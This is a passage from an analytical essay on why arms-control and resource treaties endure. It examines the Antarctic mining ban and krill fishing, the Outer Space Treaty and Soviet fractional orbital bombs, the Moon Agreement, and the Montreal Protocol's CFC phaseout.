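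The American withdrawal clause offers a way around a veto. If the conference adopts an amendment and it has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice and leave the Protocol two years later. But a state that wanted to mine would first have to win the conference vote, which requires the support of at least 20 of the original 26. After leaving the Protocol, it would still be a party to the Antarctic Treaty, so its mine could not support a claim to the land.

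Alan Hemmings, a specialist in Antarctic governance at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, thinks these safeguards are insufficient. He and Patrick Flamm want the parties to act now to replace the ban with one that nobody could ever amend. The American position in 1991 suggests how hard that would be. The existing ban mostly requires states to wait, but a permanent one would require them to give up the minerals whatever their future price.

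### How much did the ban cost?

Estimates of what lies under Antarctica are poor. Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* (2025) gives a "potential" 70 billion tons of oil and gas off East Antarctica, where Russia says it did most of the marine surveys. If all of that were oil, it would be about 510 billion barrels, well above Saudi Arabia's proven reserves, but the two figures measure different things. Proven reserves are what companies can expect to extract at a profit, usually confirmed by drilling. Seismic surveys, which bounce sound waves off layers of rock, can only identify places where oil might have collected.

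The cost of extraction is even less certain. Nobody has produced oil in Antarctica, so any estimate would be extrapolated from somewhere warmer and closer to a port. A producer would have to cope with icebergs, sea ice and months of darkness, and then compete with oil from easier places, which is a good substitute. Even a large Antarctic field would have a low forgone value if its oil cost roughly the market price to produce.

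The years before the mining ban are better evidence of whether mining was profitable than the years since, because the ban itself could explain why nobody mined after it. Between 1961 and 1977 the parties had no agreed restriction on mining, yet nobody mined, even when oil prices soared in 1973. This suggests that companies did not expect mining to be profitable. The evidence is not conclusive, because companies also needed a secure right to a site, and nobody could grant one in Antarctica.

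### Krill and tourists

Fishing and tourism already make money in Antarctica, and governments have regulated both without banning either. The main catch is krill, a shrimp-like animal that whales, seals and penguins eat. Companies turn it into omega-3 supplements and feed for fish farms and pets. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) sets the fishing rules. It has 27 members and also decides by consensus.

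Since 1991 the commission has capped the krill catch in the Atlantic part of the Southern Ocean at 620,000 tonnes a year. In 2009 it added a rule that spread the catch over several areas, so that fleets would not take too much from one feeding ground. Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy (2024) report in *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty* that China and Russia blocked the renewal of this second rule in 2024, after members failed to agree on new catch limits together with a marine reserve off the Antarctic Peninsula. Fleets may now take the whole 620,000 tonnes in one place. China had been pressing to lift the cap and had built two ships with highly efficient equipment for catching krill.

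The effect was quick. In 2025 the fleets reached the cap and the fishery closed early for the first time, according to Marine Technology News' *CCAMLR Talks End Without Consensus on Krill Fishing* (2025), which used material from the conservation group WWF. The fishery closed early again in August 2026. The catch was about 126,000 tonnes in 2009, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules*, which relays reporting by the environmental news site Mongabay. It has since grown roughly fivefold. Norway and China have the main fleets, and China took 37 percent of the catch in 2025.

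At the commission's meeting in October 2026, Argentina and Chile again proposed the 456,000-square-kilometer reserve off the peninsula, and China and Russia again blocked it. China proposed its own reserve farther east and a new definition of reserves that would limit their size and duration and let fishing continue inside them. *Россия отстаивала свои интересы на сессии АНТКОМ*, an article in the Russian fishing-industry outlet Fishnews, gives the objections of Russia's fisheries institute, which argues that the plans for the peninsula lack a sufficient scientific basis and would push ships onto poorer grounds from January to April, the best months for krill.

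Members have set up only two reserves since they promised a network of them in 2009, according to The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas*.

This broadly fits the low-value explanation. As krill became more valuable, a rule that protected it lapsed, and members could not agree on a replacement. But the cap itself has held. Fleets stopped fishing in August two years running, even though the commission's own estimate of the allowable catch for the region is 5.61 million tonnes, about nine times the cap. Norway asked for a higher limit in October 2026 and did not get it.

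The voting rules help explain why one limit lapsed while the other survived. The rule that spread the catch had an expiry date, so a state that disliked it could end it by refusing to renew it. The cap stays in place until every member agrees to change it. The mining ban also continues without another vote, so some of its durability may come from how it was drafted rather than from the low value of the minerals.

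Tourism is growing too. Almost 120,000 people visited Antarctica in 2024–2025, according to The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026). Delegates at the Hiroshima meeting in May 2026 discussed quotas and limits on where visitors may go, but left the design of a framework to a working group. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition complained that the industry still operates under largely voluntary guidelines.

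The parties have been similarly slow to make operators pay for accidents. In 2005 they adopted a liability annex to the Protocol, covering environmental emergencies such as oil spills. Twenty years later it was still not in force, because Argentina, China, India, Japan, the United States and several others had not approved it. The mining ban, by contrast, received every government approval it needed in less than seven years.

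Some of the best Antarctic evidence for the low-value explanation is that the same states, working through closely related institutions, treated mining and these other activities very differently. But mining differs from them in more than its profits. Krill can recover if fleets leave enough of them, whereas a mine leaves a permanent hole. Limits on fishing and tourism affect existing companies, which can lobby their governments, while the mining ban affected only companies that might have come. Fishing ships can also work on the high seas without anyone deciding who owns the continent.

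### Russian surveys

Article 7 exempts scientific research, and Russia has used the exemption extensively. Rosgeo, a state geological company, has surveyed about 4.5 million square kilometers of the Southern Ocean for oil and gas, according to Daily Maverick's *The Empire strikes ice* (2025). Russia describes the work as science, but minutes from a 2019 meeting at Rosgeo's polar subsidiary give one season's objective as assessing the "mineral resource potential" of Antarctica and the surrounding seas. Daily Maverick's *Drunk Bond villain, no passport?* (2026) quotes these minutes and compares them with a report Russia submitted to the Hiroshima meeting. The report lists the same survey methods, in the same area, for the 2024–25 season.

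The ship may not have been there at all. Russia reported that the *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky* worked between the Amundsen and Ross seas that season, but tracking data placed it in the Baltic. The Estonian Navy said in December 2025 that the ship had not left Russian waters since May 2024. Daily Maverick concludes that the ship broadcast a false location and deceived the navy. An Estonian official confirmed one false signal from the ship, in September 2024. But an inaccurate Russian report would also explain the conflicting accounts.

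Even if the surveys took place as Russia described, it is hard to say whether they broke the ban, because geologists and oil companies use the same methods. One practical test is whether Russia publishes the data, since the Antarctic Treaty requires parties to share their scientific results. Klaus Dodds, a specialist in polar geopolitics at Royal Holloway, University of London, told a British parliamentary inquiry that Britain and its allies should demand a Russian commitment to the ban and more information about the ship's voyages.

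Other governments have reacted mildly. In 2023 all 29 consultative parties, including Russia, reaffirmed the ban in a nonbinding declaration. In February 2026 Jim Risch, who chairs the US Senate's foreign relations committee, accused Russia of violating the treaty. allAfrica's *US Senate Chair*, a Daily Maverick report, calls this the first public accusation of its kind from Washington and adds that the Trump administration seems unsure whether Russia has breached the 1959 treaty or the Protocol. If the surveys were prospecting, Russia has broken the ban for years without punishment. It has still not drilled, which would make sense if it expects little from Antarctic oil today but wants to know where the oil is in case that changes.

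Russia may also have its own reasons to keep the ban. In Daily Maverick (2024), Dodds writes that Moscow sees Antarctica both as a laboratory and as a "resource frontier", where it must keep countries with more capacity to exploit the continent from harming Russia's interests. The ban protects a government in that position by holding back richer or more capable competitors until it can catch up.

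*Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), by the Polish research center OSW, identifies marine life as China's main economic interest in the Antarctic and says that China may turn to minerals after 2048. It adds that China is also motivated by its rivalry with the United States in space, in which its Antarctic research facilities play an important part. The treaty therefore hasn't ended all strategic use of the continent.

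At the Hiroshima meeting, an overwhelming majority of the parties supported making the emperor penguin a specially protected species, but China strongly opposed the proposal and Russia sided with China. The penguin had officially become endangered that April. Both governments have resisted new restrictions at sea and on the ice, but neither has asked to reopen the mining ban.

### Did the freeze on claims matter more?

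The treaty may also have survived because it removed the main reason to fight. Before 1959, a station or a flag could help a state claim territory, so each state had to worry about what its rivals were building. Article IV prevented such acts from supporting a claim while the treaty is in force, so a state no longer risked losing land by leaving it empty.

This explanation fits the history of the claims better than the idea that nobody wanted Antarctica. Governments that put no value on the continent would have had little need for a careful article protecting their positions on who owned it. They all stood to avoid a long and possibly violent contest over territory, which counts as avoided harm. Because this gave them a second reason to stay in the treaty, the sufficiency version of the claim, that giving up little is enough to make restraint last, is hard to test here.

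The two explanations also overlap. Article IV prevented a military base from supporting a territorial claim, which reduced what a state could gain from building one. States therefore gave up little partly because of the treaty itself. This weakens the objection that restraint in Antarctica was easy only because the continent was worthless, although the point applies better to bases than to oil, which would be worth the same whoever owned the ground.

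The freeze on territorial claims cannot fully explain the mining ban. CRAMRA's negotiators agreed on a text that accommodated the claims without settling them and would have permitted mining. Governments could therefore have kept the freeze and allowed mining, but they chose a ban. Still, the claims made mining harder to permit, because any claimant could block the convention by refusing to join, and two claimants refused.

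Discovery of an oil field worth drilling would help to separate these explanations. It should weaken the ban if the ban depends on low value, but if the ban depends more on the freeze on territorial claims, governments might still leave the oil alone rather than reopen the dispute over who owns it. For now, the pressure is clearest in Marie Byrd Land, the only sector that no state claims. China announced plans in 2025 for a summer station there, and Russia plans to expand its long-dormant Russkaya base for year-round use. Neither station can support a claim while the treaty is in force, so if territory is part of the motive, both governments are preparing for a time when the treaty no longer applies.

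## The Outer Space Treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the Outer Space Treaty for signature on 27 January 1967, and it took effect on 10 October. More than 110 states have since joined. The treaty's arms control rules are in Article IV, which is stricter about the Moon than about Earth orbit.

The first paragraph of Article IV bars parties from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit around the Earth, installing them on celestial bodies, or stationing them in space "in any other manner". The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction, but people commonly take the term to include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*. The second paragraph reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes. It forbids military bases, installations,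 fortifications and maneuvers there, as well as tests of any kind of weapon.

Much military activity in space remains legal. Article IV does not apply to long-range ballistic missiles, because their warheads pass through space without entering orbit. Governments may photograph each other's territory from orbit. They may also orbit conventional weapons, such as a satellite that fires a projectile or a laser. *Outer Space Treaty May Ban Strike Weapons*, a letter in Arms Control Today, argues that the treaty may already prohibit these weapons, and some analysts agree because the treaty refers so often to peaceful purposes. The text gives this reading limited support, since Article IV reserves only the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes. The Kennedy administration also deliberately used "peaceful" to mean non-aggressive rather than non-military, according to Stephen Buono's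 *The Province of All Mankind* (2025), a history of American space policy.

### What an orbiting bomb was worth

American experts doubted the value of orbiting bombs before anyone had launched a satellite. Buono recounts that a 1949 conference at the Rand Corporation, a government-funded think tank, judged atomic warheads too heavy for the rockets of the day. In 1955 the National Security Council concluded that a satellite would "always be a poor choice" for attacking targets on Earth. In 1958 Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, forbade the Air Force to consider the idea in its plans.

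Land-based missiles were better weapons than bombs in orbit. A crew can fire a missile at its target at any time, but a bomb in low orbit circles the Earth in about ninety minutes while the planet turns beneath it, so it is seldom in the right place to hit a particular target. A country would need many bombs in orbit to have a few within reach. Each would also have to slow down to leave orbit and then fall accurately over thousands of miles. In 1962 American intelligence analysts rated orbital weapons worse than land-based missiles on accuracy, reaction time, flexibility of targeting and vulnerability, and expected this to hold until the end of the decade. They thought the Soviet Union might still orbit a bomb for propaganda.

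Cost was another drawback. Two Air Force engineers who wanted crewed satellite bombers conceded that these would need much more thrust, and so more money, than aircraft or missiles, but pointed out that the Egyptians had managed to pay for the pyramids. Other enthusiasts argued that bombs in orbit would be safe from surprise attack, so a president could wait to check an alarm before giving the order to fire. But the United States already had much of that security in its missile submarines, which an enemy could not easily find.

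Some officials valued the option more highly. In 1962 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles on land and in submarines, and that a ban would let the Soviet Union develop them secretly without fear of being overtaken. Thomas Schelling, an economist and leading theorist of arms control, thought orbital weapons were unlikely to replace any existing weapon but might help to deter a surprise attack. He attributed the public outcry against them to "intellectual laziness".

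By July 1963 the intelligence agencies had found no evidence that Moscow seriously planned to station bombs in orbit. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63, July 15* (1963) does warn that the Soviet Union could orbit one or a few at any time and at fairly small cost, but the analysts expected anything it could orbit in the next year or so to add little.

When Kennedy's senior advisers met that October to settle the US position, the military wanted to keep the right to orbit small nuclear weapons. Paul Nitze, speaking for the Defense Department, said that no one had a clear idea why. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, replied that people would understand the ban to cover every nuclear weapon, and the military's representative agreed. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals*, Rusk also worries that moving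 too quickly on "less significant matters" would create an illusion of progress while Berlin and Vietnam remained unresolved. His remarks are unusually direct evidence of a selection effect, because he was discussing which agreements were within reach and regarded the ban as one of the smaller ones.

The evidence about Soviet thinking is weaker. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that the rockets that had launched cosmonauts could carry other loads to any place on Earth. From March 1961 his government funded three successive designs of a rocket that could send a warhead along an orbital path, but the rockets would have been launched only in wartime. Two of the designs predated any promise to keep bombs out of orbit, so the promise does not explain the choice to launch only in wartime. In October 1962 Soviet diplomats still wanted the United States to close its bases in Europe and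 Asia in exchange for a ban, but a year later they no longer asked for this.

### Spy satellites and inspection

Both governments cared much more about reconnaissance satellites than about bombs in orbit. The Federation of American Scientists' *National Security Action Memorandums (NSAM)* records that in May 1962 Kennedy ordered a review of all space negotiations to make sure none restricted American reconnaissance satellites. The CIA feared that Soviet negotiators would demand a ban on spy satellites in return for a ban on bombs. By October 1963 the Soviet Union was flying its own spy satellites, and Rusk thought it was tacitly accepting American ones. The CIA's representative said that the threat to spy satellites had been his agency's only problem with the ban on bombs. Buono calls Soviet acceptance of these satellites "the biggest prize of all". That acceptance gave both sides a reason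 to keep the bargain, separate from their weak interest in the bombs.

American officials at first opposed any ban without inspection. Kennedy asked whether each side could watch the other with its own equipment. In September 1963 Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who worked on the question, spoke privately with Igor Usachev, a Soviet diplomat, who told him that Moscow had been "very wary" of inspection. Garthoff replied that Washington would not insist on it. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, soon publicly proposed a ban, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). The UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding version on 17 October 1963, and the 1967 treaty made the ban legally binding.

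Inspection was unnecessary partly because a few bombs in orbit would have had little value. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, told the October meeting that the United States would have reason to worry if 100 to 500 objects appeared in orbit. A force that size would be easy to see, and a smaller one would not matter much. Coe and Vaynman's model also implies that lower stakes allow lighter inspection.

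The United States still wanted the right to withdraw. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, thought this right was especially important because there would be no inspection. One draft gave "technological advance" as a possible reason for reopening the question. Rusk objected that this seemed to imply the United States would deploy an orbital weapon once it had developed one. The 1967 treaty allows any party to withdraw on a year's notice, and none has done so.

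There were other reasons for restraint besides the weapon's low value. Foster's agency feared a "grim game" in which each new weapon in space would prompt a countermeasure, and then a response to the countermeasure. Much of the public also saw space as a place of peace, and American nuclear tests in the Pacific in 1962, some of them in space, had caused protests from Tokyo to London. These concerns probably mattered, but they did not have to overcome strong military demand for the weapon.

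### The Soviet weapon that went partway around

On 3 November 1967, less than four weeks after the treaty took effect, US defense secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union was probably testing a new way to attack from orbit, which he called a fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS (*News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, 1967).

An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles, where radar can detect it from far away. A FOBS rocket would put its warhead into an orbit only about 100 miles up. Before the warhead completed an orbit, an engine would fire to slow it and bring it down, about 500 miles and three minutes from the target. Until then, nobody could tell where it would land. The warhead could fly below the coverage of the early-warning radars facing the Arctic, or avoid them by approaching from the south.

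On this route, the same rocket could carry only a fraction of its usual payload, and with much less accuracy. McNamara put the reduced payload at one to three megatons. The weapon could not reliably destroy missiles in their silos, and he thought its likely targets were American bombers, which need warning to get off the ground. The United States was already deploying radars that could see over the horizon, and he expected them to restore about fifteen minutes of warning. It had considered building its own FOBS some years earlier and decided against it.

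McNamara had a motive to play down the weapon, because he was resisting demands in Congress for a larger missile defense. But papers filed with his transcript suggest that others in the government shared his doubts. Two weeks before the announcement, a staff member argued in a memo to Edward Welsh, the executive secretary of the White House's space council, that FOBS would fill no gap in the Soviet arsenal unless the United States had a missile defense facing north. He therefore thought the Soviet Union was more likely practicing how to bring spacecraft home from the Moon.

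The same papers record a dispute over whether FOBS broke the treaty. McNamara said it did not, because the warhead would not complete an orbit. Welsh objected that an object is in orbit once it has the height and speed to go around the Earth, even if it is brought down early. Spurgeon Keeny, on the National Security Council staff, preferred the simpler argument that nothing suggested the test rockets had carried nuclear warheads, and that the treaty does not forbid developing or testing a rocket that could carry one. He also thought the drafters had wanted to prevent bombs from circling overhead as a threat in peacetime, not to cover weapons launched in war.

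The State Department went further than Keeny. It told American embassies that even a test with a live warhead would be legal as long as the warhead did not complete an orbit, and that the treaty would not stop the United States from deploying a FOBS. In a paper that the NRO, the US spy satellite agency, later declassified, American officials had predicted that the Soviet Union would make a similar case, calling its orbital rockets compatible with the 1963 resolution because the resolution did not restrict building them.

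On the American reading, the treaty permitted FOBS, a fairly close substitute for the weapon it banned. The Soviet Union deployed FOBS at 18 launchers around 1969. The system's main advantage soon faded because American satellites began in the 1970s to detect missile launches anywhere on Earth, whatever direction the warhead took. SALT II, signed in 1979, banned fractional orbital missiles. The United States never ratified it, but the Soviet Union had retired its FOBS by 1983, without ever having put a nuclear warhead into orbit.

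The idea has since become more attractive. In the 2000s the United States placed interceptors in Alaska and California to stop missiles arriving over the north. According to the 1967 memo, that condition had been missing. In 2021 China launched a rocket that carried a maneuverable glide vehicle around the world before releasing it. Such a weapon could approach the United States from the south. The low-value explanation would predict this development, although China may also want such a weapon for other reasons, and a flight without a nuclear warhead is legal on Keeny's reading.

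### The Moon Agreement

States gave up even less in the clauses about the Moon than in the ban on orbiting bombs. In 1959 the US Air Force studied setting off a nuclear explosion on the Moon, partly to impress the world after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Buono reports that the plan had little support in Eisenhower's administration. Technical limits, tight budgets and public opinion held back ambitious plans for lunar bases.

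Resources were more contentious. The Outer Space Treaty prevents countries from claiming territory on the Moon but does not specify whether somebody who digs up lunar material owns it. Under the Moon Agreement of 1979, the Moon and its resources are the common heritage of mankind, and the parties promise to set up an international system to manage mining when it is about to become feasible and to share the benefits fairly. Only 17 states belong. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024. American space enthusiasts had campaigned against the agreement because they feared it would discourage private investment.

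States accepted the Outer Space Treaty's limits on weapons they hardly wanted and rejected the Moon Agreement's limits on minerals they hoped to sell. This supports the low-value explanation less strongly than it seems to, because nobody could mine the Moon in 1979 and nobody can do so profitably now. Nobody could mine Antarctica profitably in 1991 either, yet several of the governments that had stayed out of the Moon Agreement agreed that year to ban mining there. The Antarctic ban treats every country alike, while the Moon Agreement would have the countries able to mine share their gains with those that could not. States may have objected more to sharing than to giving up minerals of uncertain value.

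The United States in 2015, Luxembourg in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021 passed laws recognizing private rights to resources that companies extract in space. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water. Critics reply that exclusive rights to a site would amount to a territorial claim, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids. The dispute has not been tested in practice because no one yet operates a mine in space.

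### A nuclear weapon against satellites

In February 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that would violate the Outer Space Treaty if deployed. American officials later described it as a nuclear device meant for orbit. They said Russia had not yet deployed it. President Putin denied that Russia intended to put nuclear weapons in space. The United States has not published enough evidence for outsiders to judge its claim.

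In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm Article IV and to call on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. Thirteen members voted in favor and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the resolution, arguing that a ban should cover every kind of weapon in space. The veto does not show that Russia has broken the treaty or plans to. The resolution went further than the treaty, since the State Department itself read the treaty in 1967 as allowing a country to develop such a weapon as long as it keeps the warhead out of orbit.

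The Pentagon once wanted to keep a similar option open. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the October 1963 meeting, the military apparently wanted the wording to leave room for nuclear anti-satellite weapons in orbit, although in the memorandum of the meeting Wiesner refers to anti-missile weapons. Rusk's answer settled the matter easily because nobody present could say why the weapon was needed.

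The case for nuclear weapons in space is easier to make now. Starfish Prime, the largest of the 1962 tests in space, exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 248 miles above the Pacific. Electrons from the explosion spread through the Earth's magnetic field and endangered satellites far from the blast. Few satellites were in orbit in 1962, but armed forces now depend on them for reconnaissance, communication and targeting, as *Antisatellite Warfare without Nuclear Risk* points out. Shooting down thousands of small communications satellites one at a time would be slow and expensive, whereas a nuclear explosion could disable many at once. It would also damage Russian and Chinese satellites, so it would be most useful to a country that depends on space less than its enemy does.

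Even so, Russia may be giving up less than this suggests. A nuclear missile launched from the ground could do similar damage, and Article IV does not forbid keeping one ready. The United States had anti-satellite missiles in the Pacific in the 1960s. Stationing the weapon in orbit might make an attack faster or harder to stop, and Russia would give up only that added advantage by not doing so.

### Interceptors in orbit

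In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new missile defense, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors based in space. They would try to hit enemy missiles while the missiles' engines were still burning. Article IV does not prohibit these interceptors because they would not carry nuclear weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited them until the United States left it in 2002.

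An interceptor in low orbit, like an orbiting bomb, is usually over the wrong part of the Earth, so covering one launch area all the time takes a large number of them. When a reporter asked McNamara in 1967 whether the Soviet tests would revive interest in such a system, he said no, because the available technology could not protect cities once the Soviet Union had responded to the defense. Reusable rockets have since made it much cheaper to launch large numbers of satellites. That weakens the objection about cost, but an enemy could still build more missiles or attack the interceptors.

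The United States would not break the Outer Space Treaty by deploying these weapons. The treaty does not ban conventional weapons in orbit, so the rule that has lasted covers only some of the weapons that states might want in space. Interceptors could still give an enemy a stronger reason to want the nuclear weapons that Article IV bans from orbit, because a nuclear explosion there might seem the quickest way to destroy hundreds of interceptors.

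### If orbital weapons become useful

Neither superpower stationed a bomb in orbit when doing so offered little, even though their relations were often terrible. If Russia did place a nuclear anti-satellite weapon in orbit, the first known breach of the ban would come about sixty years after the superpowers first promised restraint, when satellites had become far more important targets. That sequence would fit well with the explanation that restraint lasted because little was given up.

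A Russian breach would not establish that restraint lasts only when little is given up. Relations between Russia and the West collapsed after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. A government that had stopped caring about arms control in general might break this treaty too, whatever the weapon was worth. If China and India had similar reasons to want the weapon but still kept to the treaty, the weapon's usefulness alone could not explain the Russian breach.

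How Russia acted would also matter. Leaving the treaty takes only a year's notice, so a secret deployment would suggest that Russia still wanted others to keep their weapons out of orbit, or feared their reaction if it left. An open withdrawal would suggest that it no longer thought their restraint justified its own. If no country deployed such a weapon for another few decades, even though several had good military reasons to, the treaty would become evidence against the necessity version, which it is not now.

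## The Montreal Protocol and the substitutes for CFCs

The Antarctic and space treaties mostly banned things that nobody was doing yet. When governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, companies were already making CFCs on a large scale, and people all over the world owned refrigerators and air conditioners that ran on them.

CFCs are molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn, corrode metal or poison people, and they are cheap to make. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) dates their first commercial use to 1928, when they replaced toxic or flammable refrigerants. Manufacturers later used them to expand plastic foam, propel hairspray and clean microchips.

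The stability of CFCs also makes them dangerous, because they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees the chlorine. A single chlorine atom can then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and probably harms crops and fisheries. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of the danger in 1974. In 1985, scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. They tied it to CFCs in March 1988, six months after governments signed the protocol.

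### What the protocol required

The protocol limits each country's production and consumption of each group of chemicals, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. The original text, reproduced in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), froze the main CFCs at roughly their 1986 levels from mid-1989. It then required cuts of 20 percent from July 1993 and 50 percent from July 1998. It required only a freeze for halons, related chemicals used to put out fires. Governments soon tightened the deadlines for industrial countries at meetings in London and Copenhagen.

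| Meeting | CFC consumption at or below half the 1986 level | No CFC consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | from July 1998 | no date |
| London, 1990 | from 1995 | from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | from 1994 (a quarter of the 1986 level) | from 1996 |

The voting rules made this easier. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, and the new limits bind every party, including those that voted against them. The current rule, in the consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), also requires separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. In Antarctica, by contrast, a single party can block a new limit.

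The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join. Starting in 1990, parties could not import CFCs from these countries, and the revised text banned CFC exports to them starting in 1993. The parties also agreed to ban imports from them of products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, and to consider banning imports of products made using CFCs, such as electronics. A country outside the protocol could avoid these restrictions only by showing that it followed the same rules as the parties.

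Without trade penalties, a country outside the protocol benefits from the ozone layer that others protect and may also win business from the factories they close. The penalties cut it off from suppliers and customers, and it loses more of them as more countries join. Barrett later argued that the trade measures solved the enforcement problem.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person could delay each step by ten years. In London the parties also created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Under Article 5, developing countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon" this money and on access to technology. If the help is inadequate and a country cannot comply, it may notify the other parties, who then hold off noncompliance proceedings until they have met to decide what to do. China joined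 in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to create the fund. These two countries gave up little at least partly because others paid for the switch.

Some provisions spared countries the most expensive cuts. The parties can exempt uses they agree are essential, and for years they exempted asthma inhalers. The revised protocol does not count recycled CFCs or CFCs entirely used up in making other chemicals. A concession to the Soviet Union let a country finish CFC plants it had already planned and add their output to its 1986 baseline.

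### The case that countries gave up little

In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that taking part in the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing cancers. Barrett points out in a study for the FAO that, by the same analysis, the benefit would still have been $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost, if the United States had made the cuts alone.

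On these figures, the United States stood to gain from giving up CFCs whatever other countries did, because its own CFCs were doing it far more harm than the $21 billion it would save by continuing to use them. Other countries' restraint was worth a further $2,202 billion to it in avoided harm. Barrett also notes that several countries had acted alone years earlier, including the United States, which banned CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s. He concludes, as he had in an influential 1994 article, that the protocol "may not have achieved much more" than countries would have done without it.

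A 50 percent cut was deep compared with the situation at signing, which is one of the baselines Downs and colleagues suggest. Barrett instead compares the cut with what governments would have chosen on their own.

The EPA's figures are an unreliable guide to that choice. They suggest that acting alone was well worthwhile, but industry blocked the EPA's 1980 proposal to freeze the remaining uses of CFCs. The bans on CFC spray cans had cost almost nothing, because people could switch to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants. A wider ban would have hurt companies that could lobby against it, whereas many of the people it would have saved from cancer did not know they would benefit. Even in 1987, President Reagan had to overrule members of his administration to approve the treaty. However, because of a lawsuit, the EPA had to decide that year whether to regulate CFCs at home, so the United States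 might have adopted some limits without the treaty.

Supporters of the low-value explanation also cite DuPont, which made about half the CFCs sold in the United States. It had long opposed regulation, but in 1986 it endorsed an international limit and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In early March 1988 it still rejected calls for a rapid phaseout. Later that month, after an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was declining, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs.

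DuPont had little to lose. Dugoua reports that CFCs brought in 2.2 percent of its revenue in 1986 and employed 0.9 percent of its workers. They were also a cheap product with many competitors, and new chemicals might earn more. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives. But DuPont still needed five years and a regulated market before it would have a replacement to sell.

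Murdoch and Sandler (1997) tested the low-value view statistically in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*. If each country cut CFCs only as far as suited it, given what the others were doing, richer countries should have cut more, because they are willing to pay more for the same protection. The cuts of the late 1980s fit that pattern, rising almost in proportion to national income. Sandler and Murdoch call them "entirely consistent with non-cooperative behavior" in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*. On this reading, the protocol recorded cuts that countries were already making voluntarily.

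*The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Wagner, 2009) objects that most of the emissions data were imputed, or calculated to fill gaps. The cuts in those data are larger than the ones countries reported to the UN, and the calculation may have produced the link with income. *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* (Murdoch and Sandler, 2009) answers that policymakers had only these figures at the time. That is a reasonable defense of using the data to study what governments believed, but not what they did, since some of the voluntary cuts may never have happened.

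The timing of the cuts also makes them hard to interpret, because a country that cut its emissions in the late 1980s may have been preparing for the limits it had just signed. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) compares the emissions expected under cooperation with those expected if each country acted for itself, and concludes that the protocol had a real effect.

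### Did the protocol produce the substitutes?

In 1987, chemists knew roughly which kinds of molecules might replace CFCs. CFCs destroy ozone because of their chlorine, so a substitute needed a similar structure with less chlorine or none. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12, a common refrigerant, with hydrogen gives HCFC-22. Replacing both gives HFC-32. Inventors had been patenting HCFCs and HFCs since the 1930s, and companies already made HCFC-22 on a large scale. After the 1974 warning, some companies also patented ways of producing HFCs, according to C2ES (2015), an American climate policy group.

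Although possible substitutes were already known, companies still had to find out whether the most promising ones were toxic, how to make them cheaply and how to adapt equipment built for CFCs. Around 1981 manufacturers estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and they stopped their research because regulation did not seem imminent.

Dugoua, an economist at the London School of Economics, asks whether the protocol revived that research. She counts the US patents and scientific articles that mention at least one of 14 likely substitutes. She finds 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles, with a sharp rise after 1987.

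Chemical research might have grown in those years for other reasons. Dugoua therefore compares the substitutes with chemicals from the US government's list of hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. She selects the 28 whose counts were changing most like those of the substitutes before 1987. If the substitutes' counts later grew more than those of the comparison chemicals, she attributes the difference to the protocol. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the counts for the two groups would have continued to move together without the protocol.

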